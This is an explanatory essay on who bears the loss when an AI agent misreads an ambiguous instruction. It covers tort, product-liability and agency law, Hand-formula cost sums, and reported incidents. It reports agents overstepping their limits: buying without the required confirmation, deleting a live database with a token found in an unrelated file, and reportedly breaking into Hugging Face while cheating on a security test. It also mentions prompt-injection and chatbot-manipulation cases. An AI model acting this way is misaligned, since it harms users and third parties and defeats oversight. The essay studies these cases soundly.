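# Who pays when an AI agent misreads an ambiguous instruction

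## What a misreading is, and who can be asked to pay for it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions towards a goal that someone sets in ordinary words. It can buy things, delete files, send messages and run code. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to read and decide whether to send, but an agent with access to the mailbox can also send it. *Acting with AI* (Yiheng Yao, 2026), a paper on how tort law should treat such systems, uses the example instruction "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week". An agent may search several airlines, enter the card details and complete the booking without further input from the user.

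Ordinary words often have more than one meaning. People who work together settle on the right one from shared knowledge, mostly without noticing. An agent may lack that knowledge, and sometimes it acts on a meaning that the sentence permits but the speaker did not intend. When someone loses money, data or a customer as a result, a court, an insurer or two companies' lawyers have to decide whether that person bears the loss or can recover it from the company that built the agent, the business that deployed it, the person who gave the instruction, or several of them in shares.

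Suppose the owner of a small design firm tells an agent to "clear out the old client files", meaning the duplicates on a laptop. The agent instead deletes the shared archive of finished projects. The owner loses $40,000, and a client whose files were in the archive loses $20,000. The agent's reading fits the words of the instruction, because finished projects are old client files and deleting them is a way of clearing them out, but the owner can fairly protest that nobody would want this.

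### What counts as a misreading

An agent misreads an instruction when it acts on an interpretation that the wording allows but the user did not intend. If the wording rules the interpretation out, the agent has disobeyed. If the user intended it but later regrets it, the agent did its job.

Instructions leave different things open:

- Which objects: "Cancel the Smith order", when two customers called Smith have orders open.
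- What scope: "Tell the team the launch has slipped", when the team could be six people or the whole department.
- Which means: "Get me to Chicago by noon", with no word on whether a $1,400 fare is acceptable.
- Whether to act or only report: "Find me a hotel near the venue", which could ask for a list or for a booking.

The design firm's instruction was ambiguous in three of these ways. "Old client files" could mean duplicates or finished work. The job could cover only the laptop or also the shared archive. "Clear out" could mean erasing the files or moving them to cheaper storage. A confirmation step, in which the agent states what it is about to do and waits for approval, would have given the owner a chance to catch a misreading of any of the three.

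Agents and chatbots also cause losses that have little to do with the wording of an instruction, sometimes by inventing facts. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, recounts how New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a survey of policies for harms by AI agents, describes the case of Jake Moffatt. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could claim a bereavement fare up to 90 days after travelling, but the airline required the request before the flight. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found for Moffatt and held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him. Moffatt had asked a clear question, so the loss could not be traced to his phrasing.

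An agent can also obey hostile text that an outsider has planted where the agent will read it. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, startup founder Bretton Auerbach described a fraudulent web page that asks in large type for a credit card number. Haykel gives a cruder example, in which users manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot directly through the chat window in December 2023 and got it to agree to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. In both cases somebody set out to make the system go wrong, and that person is the obvious one to blame, if the victim can find them.

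Agents can also pursue a goal nobody set. Farrar reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which surprised the agents' builders. Yao offers a way to spot such cases from the interaction log, the timed record of an agent's instructions, tool calls, approvals and results. If ordinary means-to-an-end steps connect the user's goal to the harmful act, the agent chose a bad means. If no such steps connect them, or if the agent adopted a new final aim that no person ever saw, it substituted a goal of its own.

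A single incident can contain more than one of these failures. Yao discusses a coding agent whose operator had let it find bugs, propose fixes, reply to comments and blog about the work. When a software maintainer rejected its contribution, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Yao argues that the attack had no basis in what the operator had asked for, even though blogging was part of the job.

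Distinguishing misreadings from the other cases matters for deciding who pays because the developer can argue that the user could have been clearer, an argument it lacks in most of the other cases. Air Canada could hardly have said that to Moffatt. The user can reply that the developer sold a product for taking instructions in ordinary words, and ordinary words are ambiguous. Much of the disagreement over who should pay is about how much weight each argument deserves.

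### Three reported incidents

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could type, click and scroll in its own web browser, as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). Within weeks the reporter Geoffrey Fowler tried it on his household chores and described the results in The Washington Post (*I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life*, 2025). He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", gave it his address, and logged it in to his grocery delivery services, which had his credit cards on file. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to another service, Instacart, and he walked away from the computer. A few minutes later he learned from his phone that he had bought a dozen eggs for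 $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, and the rest was delivery, fees and a tip.

Fowler's view was that he had asked for information and the agent had "gone rogue". Read strictly, "find" is on his side. Still, people often say "find me" when they want the thing itself, and this user had supplied an address, logins and leave to fill a basket. It is fair to call the purchase a misreading, of the act-or-report kind, though it lies close to the edge of what the words allow. A test Fowler ran in the same week shows how unsteady the agent was on exactly this point. He told it to go into his internet account and "see if you can find me a less-expensive plan", and there it found a plan, reported it and bought nothing. (It did get the price wrong: the site offered $13 off his bill, and Operator announced a plan at $13 a month. That was a mistake about the web page, and no rewording of the request would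 have cured it.)

The egg purchase is an easier case than many because it also involved a second failure. OpenAI had foreseen this sort of error and designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, but it bought the eggs without asking. The company told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and "enhanced detection of ambiguous scenarios", in which the model should ask the user by default.

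The Davos incident is a clearer example. Yao retells it from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In CBS News's slightly different account, the money was for the speaking slot itself. CBS names the agent's maker as Tasklet, a company that automates routine business tasks. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions.

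Sponsoring an event is a familiar way to get on its stage, so an instruction to arrange a slot that doesn't mention money can be read to include sponsorship. Heyneman clearly did not intend that, so Davos is a true misreading, about how to get the slot. A budget cap anywhere in the prompt would make it disobedience instead. Yao grants that when a user approves broad outreach while having only meetings in mind, the language of authorisation can "point both ways", but concludes that a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure commitment. These positions are compatible because the wording of an instruction can allow a reading that a court would refuse to treat as permission.

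Heyneman lost at most 4,000 euros, and he got into Davos in return. The people on the Swiss side, who thought they had a sponsor, may also have lost something, even though they had neither built the agent nor instructed it.

The PocketOS case is different, though it looks similar. The company makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave an account of the April 2026 incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that engineers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. To get round this, it looked for an access token (in effect a password for programs), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company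 that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the live database and its backups.

Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it, by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

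Crane and Railway blame each other for a good deal, but they agree that nobody had asked for a deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". The agent wrote much the same in an explanation that Crane obtained afterwards, adding that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Such an explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible confession as easily as a plausible excuse, but on this point it fits what the two companies report. The agent was pursuing a remedy it had chosen itself, and it acted on a wrong belief about how Railway's storage worked.

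The PocketOS deletion was not a misreading about means, because no reading of a routine staging task includes destroying a live database. In the Davos case, by contrast, "Arrange a speaking slot" names a result that a sponsorship can deliver. Abdelwahab leans towards treating the deletion as a misreading about means when he writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task and that the interpretation "can drift". Yao's test would probably also group PocketOS with Davos, because a chain of steps leads from the task to the deletion. One practical check is whether a clearer sentence would have helped. "Don't buy anything" might well have saved Fowler his $31, and "spend nothing without asking me" might have saved Heyneman his embarrassment. PocketOS already had a standing rule against destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. As the agent quoted it, the rule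 covered commands in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so a strict reader could argue that it left out deleting a storage volume, but that gap did not amount to an instruction to delete one.

### Who could pay

An agent owns nothing and is not a legal person, so either somebody behind it must pay for the loss or the people who suffered the loss must bear it. By default, they bear it. The owner of the design firm loses $40,000 and the client loses $20,000 unless the law gives them a claim against someone.

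The first candidate is the developer, which may be two companies. At PocketOS, Anthropic had built the model and Cursor the coding agent around it. Crane directed his anger at Cursor and Railway and left the question of the model's maker for later. The second candidate is the deployer, the business that puts an agent to work for itself or its customers, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. The third is the user, who gave the instruction. In the archive example, the owner is both deployer and user because the firm runs the agent on its own files. If a file-storage company had offered the agent to its customers, that company would be the deployer and the owner would be only the user.

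The client is a third party, someone who did not build, deploy or instruct the agent. The rental firms that depended on PocketOS were also third parties, and Crane wrote that they had "no idea any of it was possible". If the client recovers $20,000 from the owner, the owner's loss rises to $60,000, and the owner will want to pass all of it to the developer.

Other parties sometimes pay. The company that hosts the data may have made a deletion too easy. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo one, but the programming interface that the agent used allowed none until Railway changed it after the incident. Crane complained that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab answers that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Card companies may also pay. CBS News reports that American Express has announced it will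 cover eligible customers for charges that result from "AI agent error" when they buy through specified agents. Yao notes that insurers have begun to sell policies for AI liability. Card issuers and insurers pay because they agreed to, often without anyone settling who was at fault.

### What a tort claim has to show

Someone who wants another party to pay can usually look to contract law or tort law. A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare calls contract "the law of deals" and tort "the law of duties". A contract claim rests on what the parties promised each other, while a tort claim rests on duties people owe one another even without an agreement, such as the duty to drive with care.

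In the archive example, the owner has a contract with whoever supplied the agent, and that contract may well cover lost data. The client has a contract with the design firm but none with the developer, so tort is the natural route if the client wants the developer to pay. Tort gets most of the attention in arguments about agents partly because it can apply between parties who have no contract with each other.

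The claimant in a tort case usually has to establish four things. The first is duty, meaning that the defendant had a legal obligation to take care not to harm people in the claimant's position. It is easier to argue that a developer owes this duty to its user than to the user's client, whom the developer has never heard of.

The claimant must next show breach or defect. In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant fell short of reasonable care, for instance by releasing an agent that could erase a shared archive without asking. In a product liability claim, the claimant must instead show that the product itself was defective, which in most American courts means pointing to a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used. According to Haykel, negligence claims face a practical obstacle because the industry has no clear standards for building and deploying agents,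 so a court has little to measure a developer's care against.

The breach or defect must also have caused the loss. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) sets out the usual starting point, which is whether the injury would have occurred "but for" the defendant's breach. That test rarely singles out one payer in a misreading. The archive would have survived if the agent had read the instruction differently, but also if the owner had written "duplicates on my laptop", the developer had built in a confirmation step, or somebody had kept a separate backup. Causation is even harder to trace through long chains of software. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar that one agent may distribute a task across thousands of others, and that no human can then easily reconstruct who did what.

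Courts often also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. No developer could have predicted that this agent would delete this archive on this afternoon. Yao reports that some scholars think courts should instead ask about the type of failure, which is predictable even when the particular instance is not. That seems right for misreadings, since OpenAI was already discussing "ambiguous scenarios" in February 2025. Yao accepts the point but adds that it only helps to establish that some duty exists. It doesn't determine how to divide the blame between a developer that could have foreseen vague instructions and a user who gave one.

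Last, the claimant must have suffered damage that the law recognises. A broken leg or a burnt-out shop clearly qualifies. Lost money on its own may not, because courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Much of what the design firm and its client lost may be of this kind.

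## The view that the developer should pay because the misreading is a design defect

When people give instructions, they leave out details such as which files they mean, how much they are willing to spend or who counts as "the team", because a human listener would know or ask. A company that sells an agent to take instructions in ordinary language knows this. It also decides in advance what the agent will do when an instruction could mean two things. People who think the developer should pay regard that decision as part of the product's design, like the guard on a saw. They argue that if the agent takes a drastic step based on a doubtful reading, the design is defective, and the customer's unclear instruction only exposed the defect.

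This argument treats a misreading as a defect only when the agent acts on an unclear instruction and the action is hard to undo. An agent that lists hotels when the user wanted a booking wastes only a minute of the user's time. The owner of the design firm can admit that "clear out the old client files" was a poor sentence and still say that the agent should have stopped before erasing years of finished work. The agent did not have to work out what the sentence meant to do that, and an assistant in their first week would have stopped. On this argument, the vague instruction was not a misuse of the agent either, because the developer sold it to take loosely worded instructions.

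Another argument is that the developer can prevent the loss more cheaply than the user. Users can guard only against the misreadings they think of, one instruction at a time, while the developer can change the agent once for everyone. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) calls such a party the "cheapest cost avoider", a legal term, and argues that liability for defects would push AI developers towards safer designs before release. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, writing that manufacturers can guard against hazards that the public cannot (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to make the same kind of argument about agents, for instance that an agent was defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes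 actions.

### Three kinds of defect

To win on this argument, the owner has to fit it into product liability law. The usual starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on products liability appeared in 1998. A Restatement is a treatise that sums up the law. It binds no court, but judges often follow it. Section 2 of that volume divides defects into three kinds:

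- A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", however careful the maker was. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The other bottles in the crate are fine.
- A product has a design defect when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and its omission leaves the product "not reasonably safe". Every unit shares the flaw.
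- A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and their omission leaves the product not reasonably safe.

The archive's deletion looks most like the result of a design defect. Every customer received the same agent, and the developer's design let it erase a shared folder without approval. The owner might also claim that the developer failed to warn users adequately, but that would raise the separate question of how far a warning can shift the loss to the user.

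The choice of category affects how much the owner has to prove. Liability for a manufacturing defect is strict, so the maker's care is irrelevant. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that liability for a design defect depends mostly on what was reasonable, which brings it close to negligence despite its reputation for being strict. A developer that chose sensibly among the available designs can therefore win the case even though the archive is gone.

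### Safer designs for an agent

The owner's case is much stronger with a specific safer design to point to. Herbosch counts better interfaces for human oversight among the feasible alternatives. An agent's developer has several ways to provide that oversight, or to limit the damage without it:

- Asking. The agent puts a question before it starts: "Do you mean the duplicates on your laptop or the shared archive?" This works only if the agent notices that there are two possibilities.
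- Previewing. This is a confirmation step that shows the exact folders, recipients or total price. The agent need not notice any ambiguity, but the user has to read what it shows.
- Making deletion reversible. The agent moves files to a holding folder and erases them a month later. No such trick will recall an email.
- Spending caps. A default limit would have stopped the 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos. It would probably not have stopped a $31 egg order.
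- Narrow permissions. The agent can change only the folders that the user has opened to it. The price is an agent that can do less, and users who tire of granting access may simply open everything.

A claimant can sometimes show that an alternative design is feasible by pointing to safeguards that already exist in the same product or a related one. OpenAI had already built confirmation before purchases into Operator, the agent that bought the eggs. Railway's dashboard already had an undo period, but the interface that the PocketOS agent used did not. Railway was the host, however, so the agent's developer could not have added an undo period to Railway's system. The developer could have prevented the agent from sending destructive commands there without approval, but that is a different design with different drawbacks.

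### Weighing the risk against the cost

Most courts judge a design by some version of the risk-utility test, which compares the design's dangers with its benefits. Suppose the owner of the design firm argues that the agent should have shown a preview before deleting anything. The owner would first have to show that the risk was foreseeable, which is easy if, as Herbosch notes, it is enough to foresee the category of harm. The owner would then have to show that a preview would have reduced the risk without unreasonable expense, delay or loss of usefulness. Herbosch stresses that a safer alternative is not enough by itself, because the agent without the preview must also fall below the level of safety that the law requires. The owner still has to prove causation by persuading the court that someone at the firm would have read the preview and stopped the deletion.

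Courts have a well-known way of thinking about whether a precaution costs too much. Judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A person should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that one deletion instruction in 10,000 goes wrong as the design firm's did, and that the owner and the client then lose $60,000 between them. The expected loss is $60,000 ÷ 10,000, or $6 per deletion instruction. A preview that takes someone 15 seconds, at $60 an hour, costs $0.25. If it catches every misreading, it saves 24 times what it costs, and a developer would find it hard to justify leaving it out.

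Suppose instead that the agent asks for approval at every step, such as opening a folder, sorting a list or renaming a file, and makes forty checks for each deletion instruction. The checks then cost $10 and save at most $6. That design fails the test, so the defect argument favours selective checks over constant ones. A developer that built no checks at all cannot rely on this calculation, because the claimant chooses which alternative design to propose, and a sensible claimant will propose a single check before the files are deleted. Each of the other 39 checks would have to save at least the 25 cents it costs, and asking permission to open a folder prevents almost no loss.

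The calculation so far assumes that people read what the agent shows them. If users approve 90% of checks without reading them, a single preview catches one misreading in ten and the benefit falls from $6 to $0.60, which still exceeds the $0.25 cost. But if such disasters struck one deletion instruction in 30,000 rather than one in 10,000, the benefit would be $0.20, less than the preview costs. Users who don't read a check spend less than 15 seconds on it, which helps the claimant a little. Frequent checks probably make the problem worse. Herbosch describes "alert fatigue", in which people who must constantly override warnings become less attentive to the ones that matter. An agent that asks forty times may therefore be less safe than one that asks once.

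Reversible deletion does not depend on anyone being attentive at the right moment. Suppose that keeping deleted files in a holding folder for 30 days costs $0.10 per deletion instruction, and that in nine cases out of ten somebody notices they are gone within the month. The folder then saves $5.40, so on these made-up numbers, leaving it out is the developer's hardest omission to defend.

A selective check needs a trigger. Software can recognise a delete command or a payment regardless of what the user meant, so a check before those actions is fairly easy to build. A check that appears only when the wording is ambiguous depends on the agent detecting the ambiguity, and how well agents do that is an empirical question.

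In a real case, the parties would probably dispute P most, and the developer would hold most of the evidence about it. Sharkey sees this as a reason for product liability. She argues that lawsuits over defects have an "information-forcing" role, because makers who may have to defend a design have a reason to test and monitor it. This argument is persuasive for a widely used product, because the developer can count how often users reverse a deletion or complain about one. It is weaker in the first weeks after release, when there is little data.

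Lawyers disagree about whether the claimant must produce an alternative design. Henderson and Twerski helped write the requirement into the Restatement, and in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* they defend it as the majority position in American courts. Sharkey writes that the demanding form of the requirement "has not been widely adopted", although most courts use some form of the risk-utility test. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts casebook, traces part of the controversy to the difference between allowing claimants to offer an alternative as evidence and requiring them to. The dispute may matter less than usual in the archive case, because the alternatives are familiar and the owner can describe them in a sentence. Proving what they would have cost and what harm they would have prevented could still take an expert witness,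 and a claim over $31 worth of eggs is too small to justify hiring one.

### What an ordinary consumer expects

Some courts apply the consumer expectations test, either alone or alongside the weighing of risks. Under this test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. The second Restatement adopted the test in 1965, and California still uses it for some designs. A California court in *Harcourt v. Tesla* (2026) described the standard as the "commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions" of a product's ordinary consumers, as quoted by SCOCAblog.

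This test favors the owner of the design firm fairly strongly. After decades of using office software, people expect deleted files to go to a trash folder first. Few would expect an agent to act on a casual instruction by permanently erasing a firm's finished work without asking. Fowler was similarly surprised to have bought eggs when he thought he had asked for their price.

But people also buy agents to avoid being interrupted, so an ordinary consumer may expect both no unpleasant surprises and not to be asked about every file. Herbosch finds it hard to say what an ordinary consumer would expect of a product that everyone knows is imperfect. He adds that developers can shape expectations by what they tell their customers. A prominent notice that "this agent may delete files without asking" could therefore weaken the claim without making the files any safer. Henderson and Twerski go further,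 arguing that consumer expectations cannot work as a test on their own.

Another difficulty is that no two people use an agent in the same way. In a group of cases against social media companies, a Los Angeles court rejected both design tests because everyone uses social media differently. Morgan Mitruka, writing for SCOCAblog, replies that this confuses what each user sees with the system the company designed for all of them. This reply partly applies to agents. Instructions vary endlessly, but an agent that lacks a preview before deletion lacks it for every customer. However, ordinary consumers probably don't share an expectation about whether "tell the team" includes the people in accounts.

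### Whether an agent is a product

This argument assumes that an agent is a product, which developers dispute. The Restatement's definition of a product covers tangible personal property and other things whose distribution and use are similar enough. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. Strict product liability does not apply to services.

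The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims. The judge accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas and words as products, but held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. The mother's complaints about the design included that the app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to report problems. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* calls the decision, together with a finding in the AI LEAD Act (a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products), a significant shift in judicial thinking.

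That may give too much weight to a single early trial court ruling, made when the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The case will probably not produce a final answer either. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle it and several others, and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

Other courts have disagreed about whether software that resembles an agent in some respects is a product or a service. The Los Angeles court that rejected the design tests also held that social media platforms are services, and compared the claims to "trying to fit a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". In *Neville v. Snap*, which concerned young people who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, another judge in the same county called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy"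 and let the product claims continue. In 2023, a federal court declined to classify whole platforms and instead looked at particular features, some of which it thought were similar enough to tangible goods to be treated as products.

AI companies still dispute that their systems are products. National Law Review describes this as an unsettled threshold question in the consolidated California cases over ChatGPT, where OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". OpenAI has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing partly that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

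Agents look easier to classify as products than chatbots do. The *Garcia* court distinguished an app's design from the words that appear in it, and the owner of an erased archive is objecting to the deletion and the lack of a check before it, which have little to do with words. Sharkey's account of the service exemption also supports treating agents as products. Courts created the exemption for professionals such as doctors, accountants and architects, who exercise human judgement for a particular client, whereas the design firm bought something in which software replaces the human. A developer could answer that an agent tailors its work to each client much as an accountant does, and that the developer runs the agent on its own computers and changes it every few weeks, unlike the seller of an ordinary product.

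If the developer won that argument, the owner could still sue for negligence. The social media claimants in Los Angeles lost their product claims and then, in March 2026, persuaded a jury that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms. Since the risk-utility test already resembles negligence, comparing a $0.25 check with a $6 expected loss would work much the same way in either claim. The owner would lose the consumer expectations test and any chance of strict liability, which is a real loss but doesn't defeat the central argument.

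When one company built the model and another built the agent around it, the owner also has to decide whose design was defective. Sharkey argues that a company whose model goes into other firms' products may be liable for a defective component, and the *Garcia* court allowed a claim of that kind to proceed against Google. If the defect is a missing preview, the company that built the agent is the natural defendant. The model's developer becomes a more plausible defendant if the agent's instructions required a preview and the model skipped it.

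### A reading that nobody designed

Developers can also say that they never designed the interpretation that caused the loss. No engineer wrote a rule that "old client files" means finished projects. The agent produced that reading from the instruction, the folders it found and a model with billions of adjustable numbers, and it might have produced a different one the next day. In a May 2026 motion to dismiss a suit over a user's suicide, Google made the related argument that chatbots' "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

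The argument has some force against a claim that the agent should have understood the sentence better. Herbosch discusses a similar case in which the victim of a self-driving car crash would have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that particular scenario. Nobody can test every scenario, and a court may find it unreasonable to expect a developer to discover every possible improvement. The same reasoning applies to ambiguous sentences, because there is no limit to how many there can be.

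The owner's better claim is that the agent could erase a shared folder without approval, however it read the instruction. Engineers either decided to allow this or left the matter open, which has the same effect. A preview of what will be deleted works for every deletion, including those that follow from readings nobody imagined.

This reply, and with it the design defect argument, is weaker for routine messages than for irreversible deletions and large payments. Deletions and payments are few enough that a developer can put a check before each one, but an office agent sends messages all day. Suppose an agent told to "tell the team the launch has slipped" messages the whole department, and a salesperson passes the news to a customer. Nothing about the action marked it as dangerous. Only a design that noticed the ambiguity or asked before every message would have helped, and the forty-check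 sum suggests that a court would consider asking that often too burdensome to require.

### From one bad result to a defect

Herbosch also argues, in the developer's favour, that a wrong output that causes damage does not by itself show that the agent was defective. Neither design test demands perfection. An agent that misreads one deletion instruction in 10,000 may do better than the people who used to do the work. Herbosch suggests the risk of doing the same job without AI as one possible measure of reasonable safety.

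The claimant therefore needs evidence about the design as well as the accident. The interaction log can show whether the agent ever paused for approval. Repeated runs of the same instruction can show whether the deletion recurs, if the developer still has the same version of the agent. Evidence that human assistants also make mistakes does not defeat the claim, because the main comparison is with a safer agent. If a $0.25 preview would have prevented most of the losses, the developer cannot excuse its absence by pointing to a careless human assistant.

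When a claimant cannot identify what went wrong inside the product, Section 3 of the same Restatement allows a court to infer a defect from the accident itself. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. If a new kettle catches fire the first time someone switches it on, for example, the buyer does not have to identify the faulty part.

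For misreadings, the word "solely" helps the user, since a vague instruction may have contributed to the loss without being its only cause. The other condition is harder to meet because even well-designed agents sometimes misread ambiguous sentences, whereas properly made kettles do not burn. A misreading alone is therefore weak evidence of a design defect. Inferring a defect would be more natural in a case like PocketOS, where nobody had asked for a deletion. Even there, the developer would blame the token the agent found and the way Railway stored its backups.

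Herbosch proposes another way to avoid proving a design defect: treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect. His argument depends on what counts as the product. If the product includes the training process, the choice of data is part of its design. But if the product is only the finished set of parameters and operations that turns an instruction into an action, the data is more like a material used to make it, and bad data is like bad glass in a bottle. The developer would then be liable however careful it had been. Herbosch thinks this would correct a regime that too often leaves the cost with victims or deployers, and he would consider extending it to inadequate training in general. He acknowledges that no established case law treats training data this way and that bad data is only one source of wrong outputs.

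The idea is attractive when an agent learned from mislabelled examples, but it helps less when the instruction was ambiguous, because an agent trained on flawless data can still face a sentence with two meanings. The owner of the design firm would also have to find the bad data in an enormous amount of text that the developer controls, and then connect it to one deletion.

Fowler's egg purchase fits the manufacturing argument better. OpenAI intended Operator to ask before any purchase, but the agent bought the eggs without asking, so the product literally departed from its intended design. However, Fowler did not receive a bad copy. Other subscribers used the same agent, and a court could well treat occasional lapses as part of its design and apply the reasonableness test. If courts did accept the manufacturing argument, a developer's published promises about when its agent will ask would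 become the standard for strict liability, and developers would have a reason to promise less.

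## The view that whoever gave the instruction should pay

Only the owner of the design firm knew what "clear out the old client files" was supposed to mean, and could have added "the duplicates on my laptop" in a couple of seconds. Unlike the developer, the owner also knew what the archive was worth and whether a backup existed. If the agent had guessed right, the owner would have kept the whole benefit, a tidy laptop and a free afternoon. People who think the instruction-giver should pay see no reason for someone to keep the gains from delegating work and pass the losses to somebody else.

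Supporters of this view can point to what happens when a firm gives the same job to a junior employee. If the employee erases the archive, the firm will rarely recover $40,000 from them, and under vicarious liability it is usually liable to the client for an employee's carelessness at work. Businesses accept this as a cost of having staff.

If a developer had to cover the losses from misreadings, it would raise its price for all users, including those who always name the exact folder. On the invented figures used earlier, the increase would be about $6 per deletion instruction. Users who expected someone else to pay would also have less reason to name the folder or keep a backup.

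These arguments are most persuasive about the client's $20,000, because the owner, not the client, chose the agent and the wording of the instruction. They are less persuasive about whether the developer should reimburse the owner, because the developer chose how the agent would handle ambiguous instructions. Courts have long dealt with a similar dispute between people who give orders and people who carry them out.

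### When a person misreads an order

In the law of agency, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. For example, a stockbroker who buys shares for a customer is the customer's agent. The American Law Institute summarised this law in its Restatements of Agency, and both the second (1958) and the third (2006) include a rule on ambiguous orders.

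Section 44 of the second Restatement deals with orders that are ambiguous because of facts the agent has no notice of. The agent then has authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, even if the belief is wrong. The principal must accept the result and cannot make the agent pay for it.

Section 2.02 of the third Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, is broader. An agent may do what the principal's words and conduct call for or imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental" to the principal's goals, as the agent reasonably understands them. The principal's meaning governs if the agent knows it. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would take the words in context, given the agent's duty of loyalty. Someone hired to drive a package across the country can therefore buy petrol on the principal's account, but not a games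 console.

A principal lost under an earlier version of this rule in Colorado in *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1935). A Wyoming savings association had lent $3,000 on a Colorado property and relied on its local agent, B. T. Smith, to pay the taxes and city assessments out of the money. The association's letters were muddled. Smith paid the assessment instalments that had fallen due, but the association later insisted it had wanted the assessments cleared in full. After the borrower defaulted, the association sued Smith and his company for $427.62. Justice Bouck found the instructions ambiguous and Smith's reading reasonable. He wrote that in such a case the loss falls on the principal and "cannot be shifted to the agent".

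Before paying anything, Smith had written more than once to say what he planned to pay, and nobody at the association corrected him. That was close to a confirmation step, and it made his case much easier.

Under comment c to section 44, an agent who should realise "the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an order ordinarily has no authority to act and must get clearer instructions first.

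This limit decided a dispute over 1,000 shares of Occidental Petroleum. In July 1972, while trading in the stock was halted, David Leahy told his broker to buy when the market opened. The broker placed the order during the halt, so Leahy got the pooled price at which trading restarted, $18.25 a share. Leahy had wanted him to wait until the shares were trading again, and by the time the firm phoned him they were selling at $16. He refused to pay. The firm sold the shares in August at $13.25 and sued him for the loss of about $5,000. Judge Donnelly held in *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy* (1978) that the broker should have noticed the two possible meanings and had taken the risk by going ahead without calling Leahy.

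Donnelly did not call the broker's reading unreasonable, but a plausible reading was not enough when another was also apparent. The firm had to pay for the whole loss, although the misreading itself had cost about $2.25 a share and the rest came from the later fall in the price.

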